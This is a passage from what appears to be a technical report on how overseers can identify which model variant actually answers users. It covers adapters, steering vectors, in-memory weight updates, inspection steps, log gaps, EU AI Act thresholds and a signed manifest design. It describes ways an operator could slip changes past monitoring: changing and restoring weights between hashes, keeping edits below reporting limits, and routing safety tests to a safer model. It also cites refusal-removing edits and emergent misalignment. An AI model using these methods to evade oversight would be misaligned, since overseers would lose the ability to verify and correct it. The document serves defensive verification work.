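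Effects on behaviour can't settle what counts as part of the model, because training, steering and extra text can all push a model towards the same behaviour. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares activations in a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B with those in the base model, and adds the average difference to the base model as a steering vector. This raised the rate at which the base model gave in to misleading cues from 18 per cent to 87 or 88 per cent, depending on the layer. A second vector, which captured the effect of putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the prompt, raised the rate to 53 or 62 per cent. A random vector of similar size made no difference. Similarly, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a trained steering vector in place of a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a user's message.

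A more workable rule starts from what a verifier needs to repeat the calculation. The input is the complete prompt, meaning all the text, images and audio that the model receives. Anything that could change the output while the prompt stays the same is part of the effective model.

System prompts count as input, even though the operator writes them and users may never see them. Earlier messages and any documents the software retrieves also count. The x in Li and colleagues' formula therefore has to mean the complete prompt, and a record that hashes only what the user typed is inadequate.

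A system prompt can change behaviour as much as an adapter can, and an evaluation with one system prompt may not hold for another. But a verifier can run any prompt on the same effective model. If every system prompt defined a new model, a service that put the date or the user's name in its system prompt would have a new model for almost every conversation. It is simpler to record the system prompt as a separate part of the input.

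Sampling settings and code that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens are part of the effective model because they can change the answer to an identical prompt. According to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*, SGLang can accept such code with a request if the operator has enabled the feature. Dynamo has a test setting that makes the model answer "Hello world!" whatever the prompt, so the weights can be correct and their hash can match even when they have no influence on the words of the answer.

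A steering vector is part of the effective model, not the prompt, even when a user sends both in the same request.

**Cached context** needs no separate entry if the same effective model produced it from the same text, because recomputing it would give the same result apart from rounding. It does need one if a different effective model produced it, such as the model before a runtime weight update. Steering adds a particular risk, because an engine that matches cached context by text alone could reuse results from a steered request for an unsteered one that begins with the same text.

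Routing determines which effective model answers, so the record for each output should name the model the router chose. The router's rules aren't part of that model, because they have no effect after the model receives the request. An overseer still needs the rules to predict which model future users will get, and to detect an operator who sends safety questions to a safer model. If a system changes models partway through an answer, the record should also include the token where the change happened, as it should for a runtime weight update.

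Taken literally, the rule also covers tiny rounding differences caused by the hardware or by other requests in the batch. A record can list the hardware and relevant engine settings, and the verifier can allow for the remaining differences when comparing outputs.

### An inspection procedure for activation changes

These steps again assume a cooperative operator and access to the server's files and running processes.

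1. **List the plug-ins.** General plug-ins for vLLM register under the name `vllm.general_plugins`, as vLLM's *plugin system* explains. Running this command in the server's own Python environment lists them:

```
python -c "from importlib.metadata import entry_points; \
print(entry_points(group='vllm.general_plugins'))"
```

Installing vLLM-Lens registers it, and vLLM then loads it unless the `VLLM_PLUGINS` variable leaves it out. But vLLM loads plug-ins that add web addresses to the server only if the operator names them. The corresponding variable for SGLang is `SGLANG_PLUGINS`. SGLang loads plug-ins at four points during start-up, so the inspector should check the settings of every process.

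2. **Hash all the code and configuration.** vLLM (2025) promotes general plug-ins as a way to override parts of the engine without editing its source files. An inspector who hashes only vLLM's files will get the expected result on a server whose plug-ins have changed how the engine works. The hashes should cover every installed package and any custom code.

Changing a model's configuration can also change its output. SGLang's *ascend npu support new models* shows how to download standard Llama weights and change one field in `config.json` so that the engine uses a custom class that biases the model's choice of tokens. The weights file keeps its original hash. Trusted hardware can provide evidence of which code the machine started, which file hashes can't do because they only cover what was on disk.

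3. **Check launch settings and steering files.** On vLLM, check `--worker-extension-cls` again, since vLLM Hook relies on it. IBM's *vLLM.hook* keeps its settings in a folder called `model_configs`, and the inspector should hash both the settings and any vector files they point to. On SGLang, look for the `hooks` setting, and on llama.cpp for options beginning with `--control-vector`. Aleph Alpha's *Setting up user-defined steering concepts* shows the default strength, 0.062 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in the worker's configuration file.

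4. **Look for hooks in the running model.** PyTorch keeps a list of hooks for each part of a model, and *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that it also runs global hooks that apply to every part. The inspector has to list both. Timing matters, because vLLM-Lens installs its hooks only when a request first needs them, so a freshly started server will have none.

An empty list of PyTorch hooks doesn't rule out steering, because EasySteer's wrappers and vLLM Hook's CUDA graphs don't depend on those hooks. An inspector can find them by comparing the types of the model's layers and the methods of its workers with those on a clean server running the same version of the engine.

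5. **Examine the extra fields in requests.** A web server's access log usually omits the contents of requests, so the operator may need to start recording them. On vLLM, the important fields are `extra_args` and `vllm_xargs`, which vLLM uses to pass arbitrary values to plug-ins. On SGLang, look for `custom_logit_processor`.

NVIDIA groups Dynamo's additional options under `nvext`. One changes the effective model by making it always choose the most likely token, whatever the other sampling settings are. Another changes the input by bypassing the template that normally formats the prompt. A third sends the request to a particular server, which can change which model answers.

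Unusually large requests are another clue. An 8,192-byte vector takes up about 10,900 characters in base64, a common encoding for sending such data as text. A short question with that much extra data needs an explanation. This check won't find vectors stored on the server, which a request can activate by name or which may apply to all users.

6. **Compare activations with a clean server.** Load the same checkpoint on a second machine without plug-ins, send both servers the same complete prompt, and compare the activations layer by layer. If the only difference is a constant steering vector, the activations will match up to the steered layer. At that layer, every token will differ by the same list of numbers, c·v, apart from rounding. The inspector can then save that list and test what it does.

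If the difference varies between tokens, the cause may be an adapter, an edited matrix or steering that depends on the input. In any case, the inspector should replay real requests with all their extra fields, since a plain test prompt won't trigger steering that the server applies only when a request includes those fields.

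## Testing what a load-event log misses

On the day described below, the server answers users with six different effective models, but a load-event log that covers only complete checkpoints would have entries for just two of them. The first entry identifies the base model, and the second gives the hash of a merged file that the overseer has never seen.

### One day on one server

This example follows an invented day on a vLLM server that has adapter resolvers, runtime weight updates and the vLLM-Lens steering plug-in switched on. Every change in it uses a feature described in the preceding sections.

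```
09:00  The engine starts and loads an approved base model from disk
10:12  A user's request names "support"; a resolver fetches that adapter
11:40  The operator loads version 2 of the adapter under the same name
13:00  The engine restarts with a merged checkpoint, assistant-v3
15:20  A trainer on another machine changes 1% of the weights in memory
16:05  One request carries a steering vector
```

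Until 13:00, requests that don't name the adapter go to the base model alone. The six effective models are therefore the base model, the base model with each of the adapter's two versions, the merged model, the merged model after its update, and the updated merged model with steering.

The overseer keeps a register of hashes for the base model, both versions of the adapter and both parents of the merged model, but not for the merged model itself. Four logs could provide evidence about the day. We assume that nobody tampers with them, so that each is judged at its best.

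- The storage log gives the path and hash of every model file that the server reads.
- The deployment log keeps the commands that start and stop the engine.
- The interface log keeps every HTTP call to the engine, including the full contents of users' requests.
- The memory log has a hash of the weights and adapter slots on the accelerators, taken at half past every hour. The overseer compares these with hashes from a clean reference server.

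In the table, "identified" means that the entry matches something in the register or contains the whole change. "Seen" means that the entry shows that something changed but not what.

| Change | Storage log | Deployment log | Interface log | Memory log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model loads | Identified: the hash is in the register | Seen: the command gives a name | Missed: loading at start-up needs no call | Identified: the hash matches the reference server |
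| Adapter arrives on request | Identified: the hash matches version 1 | Missed: nobody runs a command | Seen: the user's request gives a name | Identified at 10:30 |
| Adapter replaced | Identified: the hash matches version 2 | Missed: nobody runs a command | Seen: the call gives the old name and a path | Identified at 12:30 |
| Merged checkpoint | Seen: the hash is not in the register | Seen: the command gives a new name | Missed: loading at start-up needs no call | Seen: the new hash has no match |
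| Weights updated in memory | Missed: the server reads no file | Missed: nobody runs a command | Seen: the calls don't identify the new weights | Seen: the new hash has no match |
| Steering vector | Missed: the vector arrives in the request | Missed: nobody runs a command | Identified: the request contains the vector | Missed: the weights stay the same |

An overseer can identify three changes from the storage log, three from the memory log, one from the interface log and none from the deployment log. Together the logs show all six changes, but the overseer still can't identify the merge or the in-memory update. To do that, the overseer would need the merge recipe and either a copy of the updated weights or the patch that produced them.

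These results depend on where and how someone collects each log. Linux keeps recently used files in spare memory. If the operator built `assistant-v3` on the same machine at 12:50, the engine might read it from memory, and a log kept by the storage device would show the file being written but not read. A log kept by the engine's file loader would record that read, and would leave out reads by backup programs, which read model files without running them.

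An interface log that covers only HTTP can miss the 15:20 update, because vLLM has an optional control service that can also pause the engine and change its weights over another protocol, gRPC. The engine's launch settings don't record the update either. They specify only the transfer method, and the trainer decides everything else. The trainer can also close the transfer channel after the update while the engine continues to answer users, so an inspector who arrives at 17:00 may find no open connection.

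The server's own model listing gives limited evidence of when an adapter loaded or whether it was replaced. In vLLM's example listing, the base model and the adapter have the same `created` value, so that field can't safely be treated as the adapter's load time. After the 11:40 replacement, a different file path would be the only sign of a new version.

### Changes made and undone between hashes

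Hourly hashes don't show exactly when a change happened. The memory log records version 1 of the adapter at 11:30 and version 2 at 12:30, so it doesn't show which version produced an answer at noon.

Periodic hashes of the weights can also miss a change completely. Suppose a trainer alters the weights at 17:35 and restores the old values at 18:20. The hashes at 17:30 and 18:30 are identical, although a different model produced every answer for 45 minutes between them. Exact restoration is practical, as verl's developers showed when they reversed one patch with another.

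Taking hashes at random times, as Shavit proposes, helps only partly. At an average of one hash an hour, the chance of missing a change that lasts *t* hours is e^(−*t*), which is 47 per cent for the 45-minute change and 92 per cent for a five-minute one. A 95 per cent chance of catching the five-minute change would require about 36 hashes an hour.

An overseer is more likely to catch a change that the operator repeats. If the operator makes the same five-minute change every day for 30 days, hashes averaging one an hour have a 92 per cent chance of catching it at least once, but hashing will not reveal the steering vector, however frequent it is.

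Scher and Thiergart describe FlexHEG, a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and compare them with the workload the operator declared. They think one version could be ready in under two years and added to existing chips. The snapshots would be harder to falsify, but the comparison needs an accurate declaration. On the example day, the operator would have to declare the merged weights at 13:00 and the updated weights at 15:20.

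The interface log partly makes up for the gaps between hashes. It would show two weight updates between 17:30 and 18:30, which is a good reason to ask questions even though the hashes match.

### Which omissions matter

Most of these changes hardly matter to an overseer who enforces a limit on training, since adding an adapter or a steering vector takes almost no computation. The in-memory update matters more, because new weights sent by a trainer suggest that a training run is under way elsewhere.

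An overseer who wants to know whether the public is using the model that passed a safety test has much more to worry about, because small changes to a model can have large effects. Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors matched full training on mathematics, and Glass and colleagues' edit along one direction removed most refusals of harmful requests.

Those changes targeted the behaviour that the researchers measured. A small adapter can also have effects far outside its training data, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest rank possible, was enough to produce this in a 14-billion-parameter model. On the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix used earlier, a rank-1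 adapter would hold 8,192 numbers and take up 16 KiB.

Small changes to a model can matter more than large ones. Quantization, for example, is often harmless even when it alters nearly every weight. A rule that exempts small files or small numbers of changed weights would therefore exempt some of the changes that matter most.

Adapters that pass safety tests separately can be unsafe when an operator combines them.

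On the example day, the in-memory update is probably the most serious omission. It affects every user after 15:20, and nobody can test the new weights later unless someone saved a copy. The replaced adapter affects only requests that name it, and the steering vector affects only one request.

### When EU law treats a modified model as new

The EU AI Act says that developers can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't say how much change that takes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the amount depends first on who makes the change.

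If the original developer changes a model, the result is still the same model. The Commission defines a model broadly because developers use techniques, such as merging and quantization, that make it hard to separate one model from the next. Everything a developer does after the start of the main training run belongs to one model's "lifecycle". The final version of the guidelines explicitly applies the compute threshold for new models only to other companies, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick.

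If the operator on the example day also developed the base model, none of the day's six effective models counts as a new model under the Act. The developer must still keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, assess that risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Further training counts towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so a long series of runtime updates could push a model past it.

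A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

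When customers fine-tune a model through an online service, it may be unclear which party modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor.

### Testing the threshold on a merge and an adapter

The guidelines estimate training compute for a typical large language model as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

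Suppose another company trains an adapter for this model on 10 million tokens. Even if the company counts a full training pass through all the base weights, the total is only 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. It would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

| Modification by another company | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times below |
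| Merge with a similar model, counting only the arithmetic | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10 trillion times below |
| The same merge, counting the second model's training | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times above |
| Steering vector averaged from example texts | None that update weights | Below |

The two results for the merge differ widely because the guidelines don't clearly specify which compute to count. Under their annex, a merged model's cumulative training compute includes the compute used to train the weights that went into it, which helps determine whether the model poses systemic risk. The one-third test concerns the compute "used for the modification", and it is unclear whether this includes the training of a second parent. If it doesn't, practically no merge will reach the threshold, whereas if it does, merging two models trained with equal compute will always exceed it.

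Shared ancestry also makes it unclear how to count training compute. A company might merge two lightly fine-tuned versions of a base model that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If it counts the base model's training once, the total stays below 10²⁵. If it counts that training twice, once for each parent, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the law presumes systemic risk. The annex doesn't address this case, but counting the shared training once seems the better reading, since the developer did it only once.

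The adapter result is less ambiguous but more troubling, because an adapter that removed a model's refusals would fall far below the threshold even though it might change the model's risks considerably. The European Commission could still find a significant change, since the guidelines call the compute figure indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more rigidly, saying that companies become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third. A company reading that page could reasonably conclude that its adapter does not give it the duties of a new model's provider.

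For most models, a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. In May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the text of 18 July 2025. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third criterion at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Enforcement has since begun. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first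 formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

### Judging a change by purpose or behaviour

For high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in law enforcement, the AI Act's test is instead whether a change after release is a "substantial modification". *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out the definition, which covers changes that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter its intended purpose.

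The European Commission says that changes to an AI system normally have no legal effect, but that a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new assessment. Whether a modification is substantial does not depend on compute, so a 16 KiB adapter could qualify. The details are unsettled, and the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

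The test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead propose measuring how much a modification changes the model's behaviour. One method compares the two versions' scores across a range of abilities. Another compares their answers question by question, which can reveal changes that don't show up in the scores. If each version gets 80 out of 100 questions right but they never miss the same question, their scores are equal even though on 40 questions only one of them is right.

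With a behavioural test, an overseer could detect when a tiny adapter changes a model's behaviour and when a move to faster hardware does not. But someone has to test every altered model extensively, and the overseer has to decide how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues deliberately set no threshold because they regard that as a legal and political choice. They suggest that less laborious measures, such as the amount of fine-tuning data, might predict behavioural change, but researchers would first have to establish how well they do.

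The AI Act also exempts some changes that the developer of a high-risk system planned and assessed in advance. An equivalent exemption for general-purpose models would suit a server whose weights change every few hours, but it would require a reliable limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that provides such a limit, and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

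### How much operators should have to report

Many people who work on AI regulation would object to asking for a record of every change. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) counts more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face alone, and argues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's general capabilities. Reviewing those versions at one hour each would take one person about 44 working years.

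Automated tests would reduce the work, but false warnings could still make the dangerous versions hard to find. Suppose 80 of the 80,000 versions are dangerous, and a test catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 76 dangerous versions and about 800 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten warnings would be false.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, write that many of the people who modify models are individuals or small companies. Regulating all of them directly could be impractical and discourage useful work. These developers may also know too little about the original model to judge the risks of their changes.

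Williams and colleagues warn that a modification can improve a model's dangerous capabilities or remove its safeguards, which would undermine rules that apply only to the original developer. They recommend requiring original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, and adding targeted duties for other companies that could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. *Defending Compute Thresholds* also allows that, in exceptional cases, a little fine-tuning can add significant capabilities. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a database of models and their modifications, with simpler requirements for small firms.

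Volume is a much stronger objection to reporting every change than to recording it. At 200 bytes per request, a server that handles a million requests a day would add 200 megabytes a day to its records, which nobody has to read unless a question arises. Most requests also share an effective model, so the example server could answer a million requests in a day and have only six effective models to list.

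Operators also have to record a change before anyone knows whether it was harmless. If a user reports a dangerous answer from 15:45, an investigator can look up the update recorded for that time and test it. If the operator recorded only changes above some size, the investigator may have nothing to test, and a dishonest operator would know how small to keep a change to avoid recording it.

Reporting needs a filter, and whether a change reaches the public is a better criterion than its size or the compute it used. The operator would then have to report the 15:20 update because it changed the model for every user, but could keep hundreds of similar updates on a closed training server in its own records.

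## Writing a record that identifies the effective model

An operator can record every effective model without repeating its full description for every answer. The operator's software describes the model in a manifest, a signed list of its components, and writes a new manifest whenever a component changes. Each answer gets a short request record that refers to the manifest in force at the time. Each of the published formats compared below lacks some necessary fields, so this design is a proposal, not an existing standard.

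### The fields of a manifest

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Name, file hash and a list of tensor hashes | The name may later refer to different files |
| Merge recipe | Method, parents' hashes and shares, random seed, merging code | The base hash may match nothing the overseer knows |
| Weight version | Label, hash of the installed weights, hash of the patch or saved copy | Answers after an update trace back to the old checkpoint |
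| Adapters, in order | Hashes of weights and configuration, scale in use, parts of the model covered | A verifier may rebuild the model with an adapter too strong, too weak or absent |
| Steering vectors | Hash, layer, strength, rule for choosing tokens | All the weights match but the answers differ |
| Number format | Precision of the weights, activations and key-value cache | A verifier can't reproduce the hash of the installed weights |
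| Tokenizer | Hash of all the tokenizer's files | The same text may become different tokens |
| Generation settings | Randomness settings, seed, any code that adjusts token scores | A verifier can't tell an unlikely choice of token from a different model |
| Engine code | Hash of packages, plug-ins and launch settings | A plug-in can change the calculation while every other field stays correct |

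The order in which the adapters are added can change the result only through rounding, but a verifier who needs matching bits has to use the same order. The record should give the scale the engine used, because some software lets a user override the value in the adapter's configuration file.

A blank steering field could mean that there was no steering or that nobody checked. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency on listing the components of software, asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. A manifest should use both labels, and "none" for a component the operator has confirmed is absent.

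A hash is also of little use to an investigator if nobody has kept the data it was computed from. For the 400-step training runs described earlier, saving every version of a 7-billion-parameter model in full would take 5.6 terabytes. Saving the starting checkpoint and 400 patches of 140 MB each would take about 70 GB. A steering vector of 8 KiB is small enough to store whole.

### Hashing the parts or the assembled weights

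An operator can hash the base, adapters and patches separately, or hash the combined weights in accelerator memory.

Hashing the parts takes little computation, because each file needs to be hashed only once for all the servers that use it. An overseer can also look up each hash in a register to find out where the model came from. But correct hashes of the parts don't prove that the engine used them as described.

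A hash of the assembled weights covers whatever is in memory, including an update that nobody logged. However, it doesn't show where the weights came from, and one model can have many such hashes. The hash changes if the model is stored in 8-bit instead of BF16, or if the server splits each matrix across eight chips instead of four. If the engine keeps adapters on separate paths, the hash has to cover the adapter slots too, and the request record still has to identify the adapter in use.

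Hashing all the weights also takes time. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses trusted hardware to produce signed evidence about a model's training and use. Hashing the 15 GB of Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds, nearly two-thirds of the total time when the model answered a single question. In a session of 50 prompts, one hash covered all the answers and took 11 per cent of the time. At the same speed, a 140 GB model would need just over four minutes. That delay is acceptable on a server whose weights change weekly, but not on one that receives new weights every five minutes.

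The same paper describes a hashing method that could work around the problem of how chips divide the weights. The method is for training data that a program reads in random order. It turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the order of the records doesn't affect the result. If the method were applied to weights, each chip could hash its own blocks and the server could combine the results.

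Suppose four blocks have the hashes 7, 12, 30 and 5, and the prime is 101. If one chip holds the first two blocks, its product is 84. The other chip's product is 150, which leaves a remainder of 49 when divided by 101. Multiplying 84 by 49 gives 4,116, which leaves a remainder of 76. A single chip with all four blocks would get 12,600, which also leaves 76. Each block's hash must include the name of its tensor and its position, because otherwise someone could swap two blocks without changing the result.

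The real calculation uses a 2,048-bit prime and took about 2.4 milliseconds per record, so using smaller blocks adds more time. Dividing a 140 GB model into 16 MB blocks gives 8,750 of them and adds about 21 seconds. Using one block for every row of 8,192 numbers would add nearly six hours. Blocks must also be small enough that none is split between two chips. The method doesn't help with differences in number format.

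Operators should always hash the parts. On public servers, they should also hash the assembled weights after every start and every change to the weights in memory. On training servers, it is more practical to hash every patch but the assembled weights only every ten updates or so.

The two kinds of hash are most useful together. A verifier can build the model from the listed parts on a reference server with the same settings and compare the assembled hashes. If they differ, the manifest is probably missing a change, although rounding errors from an adapter that the server merged and then subtracted can also cause a difference.

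### Tying an answer to a manifest

The request record should refer to a manifest by its hash, since an operator can reuse or mistype a version label. It should also contain a hash of the complete prompt, preferably after tokenization, and a hash of the output. Settings and steering vectors that apply to one request belong in the request record too. If they were only in the manifest, the operator would need a new manifest whenever a user chose a different temperature (the usual setting for randomness).

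The inference record that Chantasantitam and colleagues define is close to this. It contains hashes of the question, model, tokenizer and response, and for a chat session, also a hash of the conversation so far. It has no entries for adapters or generation settings, although their fine-tuning record has an optional entry for an adapter.

The worker that runs the model should supply the manifest's hash. A gateway that directs traffic can identify which adapter a user requested, but may not detect that the worker has since reloaded the adapter's files from disk.

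For a long answer, the simplest precaution is to record the manifest at the start and at the end. If the two manifests differ, the effective model changed partway through. They can match even if someone changed the weights and then restored them during the answer, so the record should list each stretch of tokens with its manifest. vLLM's `weight_versions` field already has the right structure, but it stores labels where it should store hashes.

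The operator also needs a fixed rule for updates that arrive mid-answer. On a public server, the engine should finish current answers before installing new weights, so that each answer has one manifest. If waiting would take too long, the engine should pause, install the weights and write the new manifest before generating another token. vLLM follows this order in its reinforcement-learning example. If the engine generated tokens before writing the new manifest, the record would attribute them to the old weights.

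### A worked example

Suppose an engine can apply two adapters to the same request, which vLLM does not allow. It is partway through a 600-token answer when a trainer updates the base weights. With invented values, the manifest for the new effective model looks like this:

```
manifest:        2, follows sha256:6c1e...a902
in force from:   2026-11-30 15:20:06 UTC, node-0417
base weights:    example-70b-instruct, sha256:9f2c...e41b
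merge recipe:    none
weight version:  2, patch sha256:b830...4f12
installed:       sha256:51ad...90c7, 8 chips
adapter 1:       support, scale 2.0, all layers
                 weights sha256:07bb...d3e8
                 config  sha256:e96f...1a40
adapter 2:       formal, scale 0.5, all layers
                 weights sha256:aa15...7c09
                 config  sha256:4d72...b5f6
steering:        none
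number format:   weights, activations and cache BF16
tokenizer:       sha256:3e08...96dd
generation:      temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95
engine code:     sha256:f2c4...0b7e
signature:       ed25519:Qm7x...Zw==
```

Manifest 1 has the same base, adapters and settings, but an earlier time, no patch and a different hash for the installed weights. The answer's own record refers to both:

```
request:         481516, follows sha256:d11f...70e3
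time:            15:20:01 to 15:20:19 UTC
input:           sha256:2b97...c8a1
output:          sha256:90e5...61fd
tokens 0-211:    manifest sha256:6c1e...a902
tokens 212-599:  manifest sha256:88d0...3f5b
cache:           kept across the change
settings:        temperature 0.2, seed 77
```

The user's temperature of 0.2 replaces the default of 0.7. The record includes a line about the cache because the new model used intermediate results from the old one.

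With the hashes written out in full, the manifest takes about 1.4 KB and the request record about 600 bytes. A binary format would reduce the request record to about 210 bytes, or 175 for an ordinary answer with one manifest. A million requests would need roughly 200 MB in binary or 600 MB as text. Copying the whole manifest into every record would add 1.4 GB.

A verifier who wants to rerun requests needs the actual tokens, which take more space. At 2,000 tokens per request and four bytes per token, a million requests come to 8 GB. The saved patch could also be larger than all the request records. If patches grow in proportion to the model, one for 70 billion parameters would be about 1.4 GB. The list of tensor hashes takes up only 23 KB for a Llama-type model with 80 layers, which has 723 tensors.

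### Protecting the record

A digital signature shows which key signed a manifest and reveals any later alteration. The signing software *model-signing 1.1.1* supports keys held in separate security devices, where they are harder to steal. But an operator can still sign a false manifest with a genuine key. CISA likewise treats checking a software inventory's accuracy as a separate task from protecting it with a signature.

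The "follows" lines in the example turn the records into an append-only log, where every entry includes a hash of the one before. If someone changes the temperature in request 481516, its hash will no longer match the one recorded in request 481517. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later entries within seconds, so somebody else has to hold a recent hash. Sending the latest hash to the overseer every hour takes only 768 bytes a day and leaves the operator at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

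Public logs do the same for signatures on model files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of software that can sign a model and record the signature in such a log. Large logs usually arrange their hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets a verifier confirm one entry without downloading the rest. An operator might still show different logs to different people, but those people can detect this by comparing the latest hashes they have received.

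An append-only log doesn't show whether the operator failed to write a record in the first place. One remedy is for the operator to send a signed receipt with each answer, giving the number and hash of that answer's record. The overseer can then collect some receipts from customers and check that the matching records are in the log. If the operator had left out 1 per cent of records at random, a random sample of 500 receipts would have a 99.3 per cent chance of including at least one whose record was missing. This works only if the operator can't tell in advance which customers will hand over their receipts.

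Publishing a hash of private weights doesn't reveal them, because nobody can guess billions of numbers, but other fields are easier to guess. Someone who knew everything in a manifest except an adapter scale between 0.1 and 10.0, in steps of 0.1, could find the scale by hashing the manifest with each of the 100 possible values. Anyone could also recognise the hash of a public base model. The operator should therefore combine the manifest with a long random number, publish the hash of the two together, and give the random number only to the verifier. Publishing on a fixed schedule also hides how often the model changes.

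The verifier can check a hash against a register without having the weights. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, a trusted authority supplies the reference hashes. For a safety rule, that authority could be the laboratory that tested the model.

### What existing formats leave out

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of files and their hashes, which the operator keeps separate from the model. The list can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer files and datasets, and an operator could sign an adapter in the same way. Verifying the signature establishes that the files are unchanged, but not that an engine loaded them. Google (2025) recommends signing models during training and verifying them before every use. This would detect altered files, but not changes made in memory after verification.

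A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components so that security teams can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. CISA's SBOM guidance covers AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. It requires hashes of executable components and lets authors leave out files that are not code, so an SBOM could arguably comply without listing any weights. The guidance also expects a new SBOM for every software version, but CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both producers and operators.

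The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published voluntary minimum elements for AI systems, including a model hash, the model's lineage and the type of tokenizer. The hash may cover the weights, the model file or other related files, so two organisations could follow the guidance and still produce hashes that can't be compared.

CycloneDX and SPDX are two common file formats for SBOMs. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* has standard names for the number format, tokenizer class and chat template. A record can use it to list `lora` as the tuning method, but the taxonomy has no standard name for the adapter's scale.

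| Format | Weights | Adapters | Number format | Tokenizer | Generation settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Hash | Hash, if signed | Only within signed files | Hash | Only within signed files |
| G7 minimum elements | Hash | Lineage only | Not named | Type | Not named |
| CISA minimum elements | May be omitted | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| CycloneDX | Optional hash | Tuning method | Named | Class and settings | Not named |

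None of the four has a dedicated field for a steering vector, the hash of the weights installed in memory or the request that a model answered. CycloneDX documents have serial numbers, but Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends a new one for each document even when the contents are the same, so a serial number can't identify a model.

An operator could put the missing information in CycloneDX's placeholder for custom properties, but the record's author chooses their names and meanings, so another company's software might not be able to interpret them. Standard names can cause problems too. The taxonomy defines a property ending in `tune_method`, but its own example uses `tuning_method`, so a program that searches for the defined name would miss an entry copied from the example.

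SPDX's AI profile is also a poor substitute for a manifest. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only information about licences. The profile's hyperparameter field covers settings chosen before training, according to SPDX's *hyperparameter*, so the temperature used to generate an answer doesn't belong there. In January, SPDX (2026) released a draft of version 3.1 that extends the format to services and operations.

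Operators can sign the manifest with existing tools. The in-toto framework for signed statements about software supports different types of content, and its maintainers invite proposals for new ones. Sigstore's Cosign tool can also sign a generic format for data that fits no existing type. Operators and overseers still have to agree on the names and meanings of the manifest's fields.

### Signs of a faulty record

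The easiest fault to find in a record is a model listed by name without a hash. The official example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists a speech model and its ancestor, `base-phoneme-model` version 0.9.0, with no hash for either. The example's links to other documents might help someone find the ancestor, but they wouldn't prove that a file found today is the one the developer used.

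A correct hash in a manifest can also become outdated if someone replaces the file and the engine rereads it. Signs of this include a file modification date later than the manifest's and a second read in the storage log with no new manifest. Modification dates are easy to falsify, so the verifier should also hash the file again. Hashing the bytes as the engine loads them closes this gap between checking a file and using it.

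A missing number in the sequence of request records may mean that a record was deleted, or that the server crashed after assigning the number but before writing the record. To distinguish the two, the server should write one entry when it accepts a request and another when the request finishes or fails. A request with only the first entry was interrupted, while a number with no entry suggests a lost or deleted record.

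Repeated entry numbers suggest that two processes are sharing a counter, or that someone has restored an old copy of the log. If entries with the same number have different contents, the verifier should compare each with the hashes the operator previously sent to the overseer.

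## Attesting the effective model with trusted hardware

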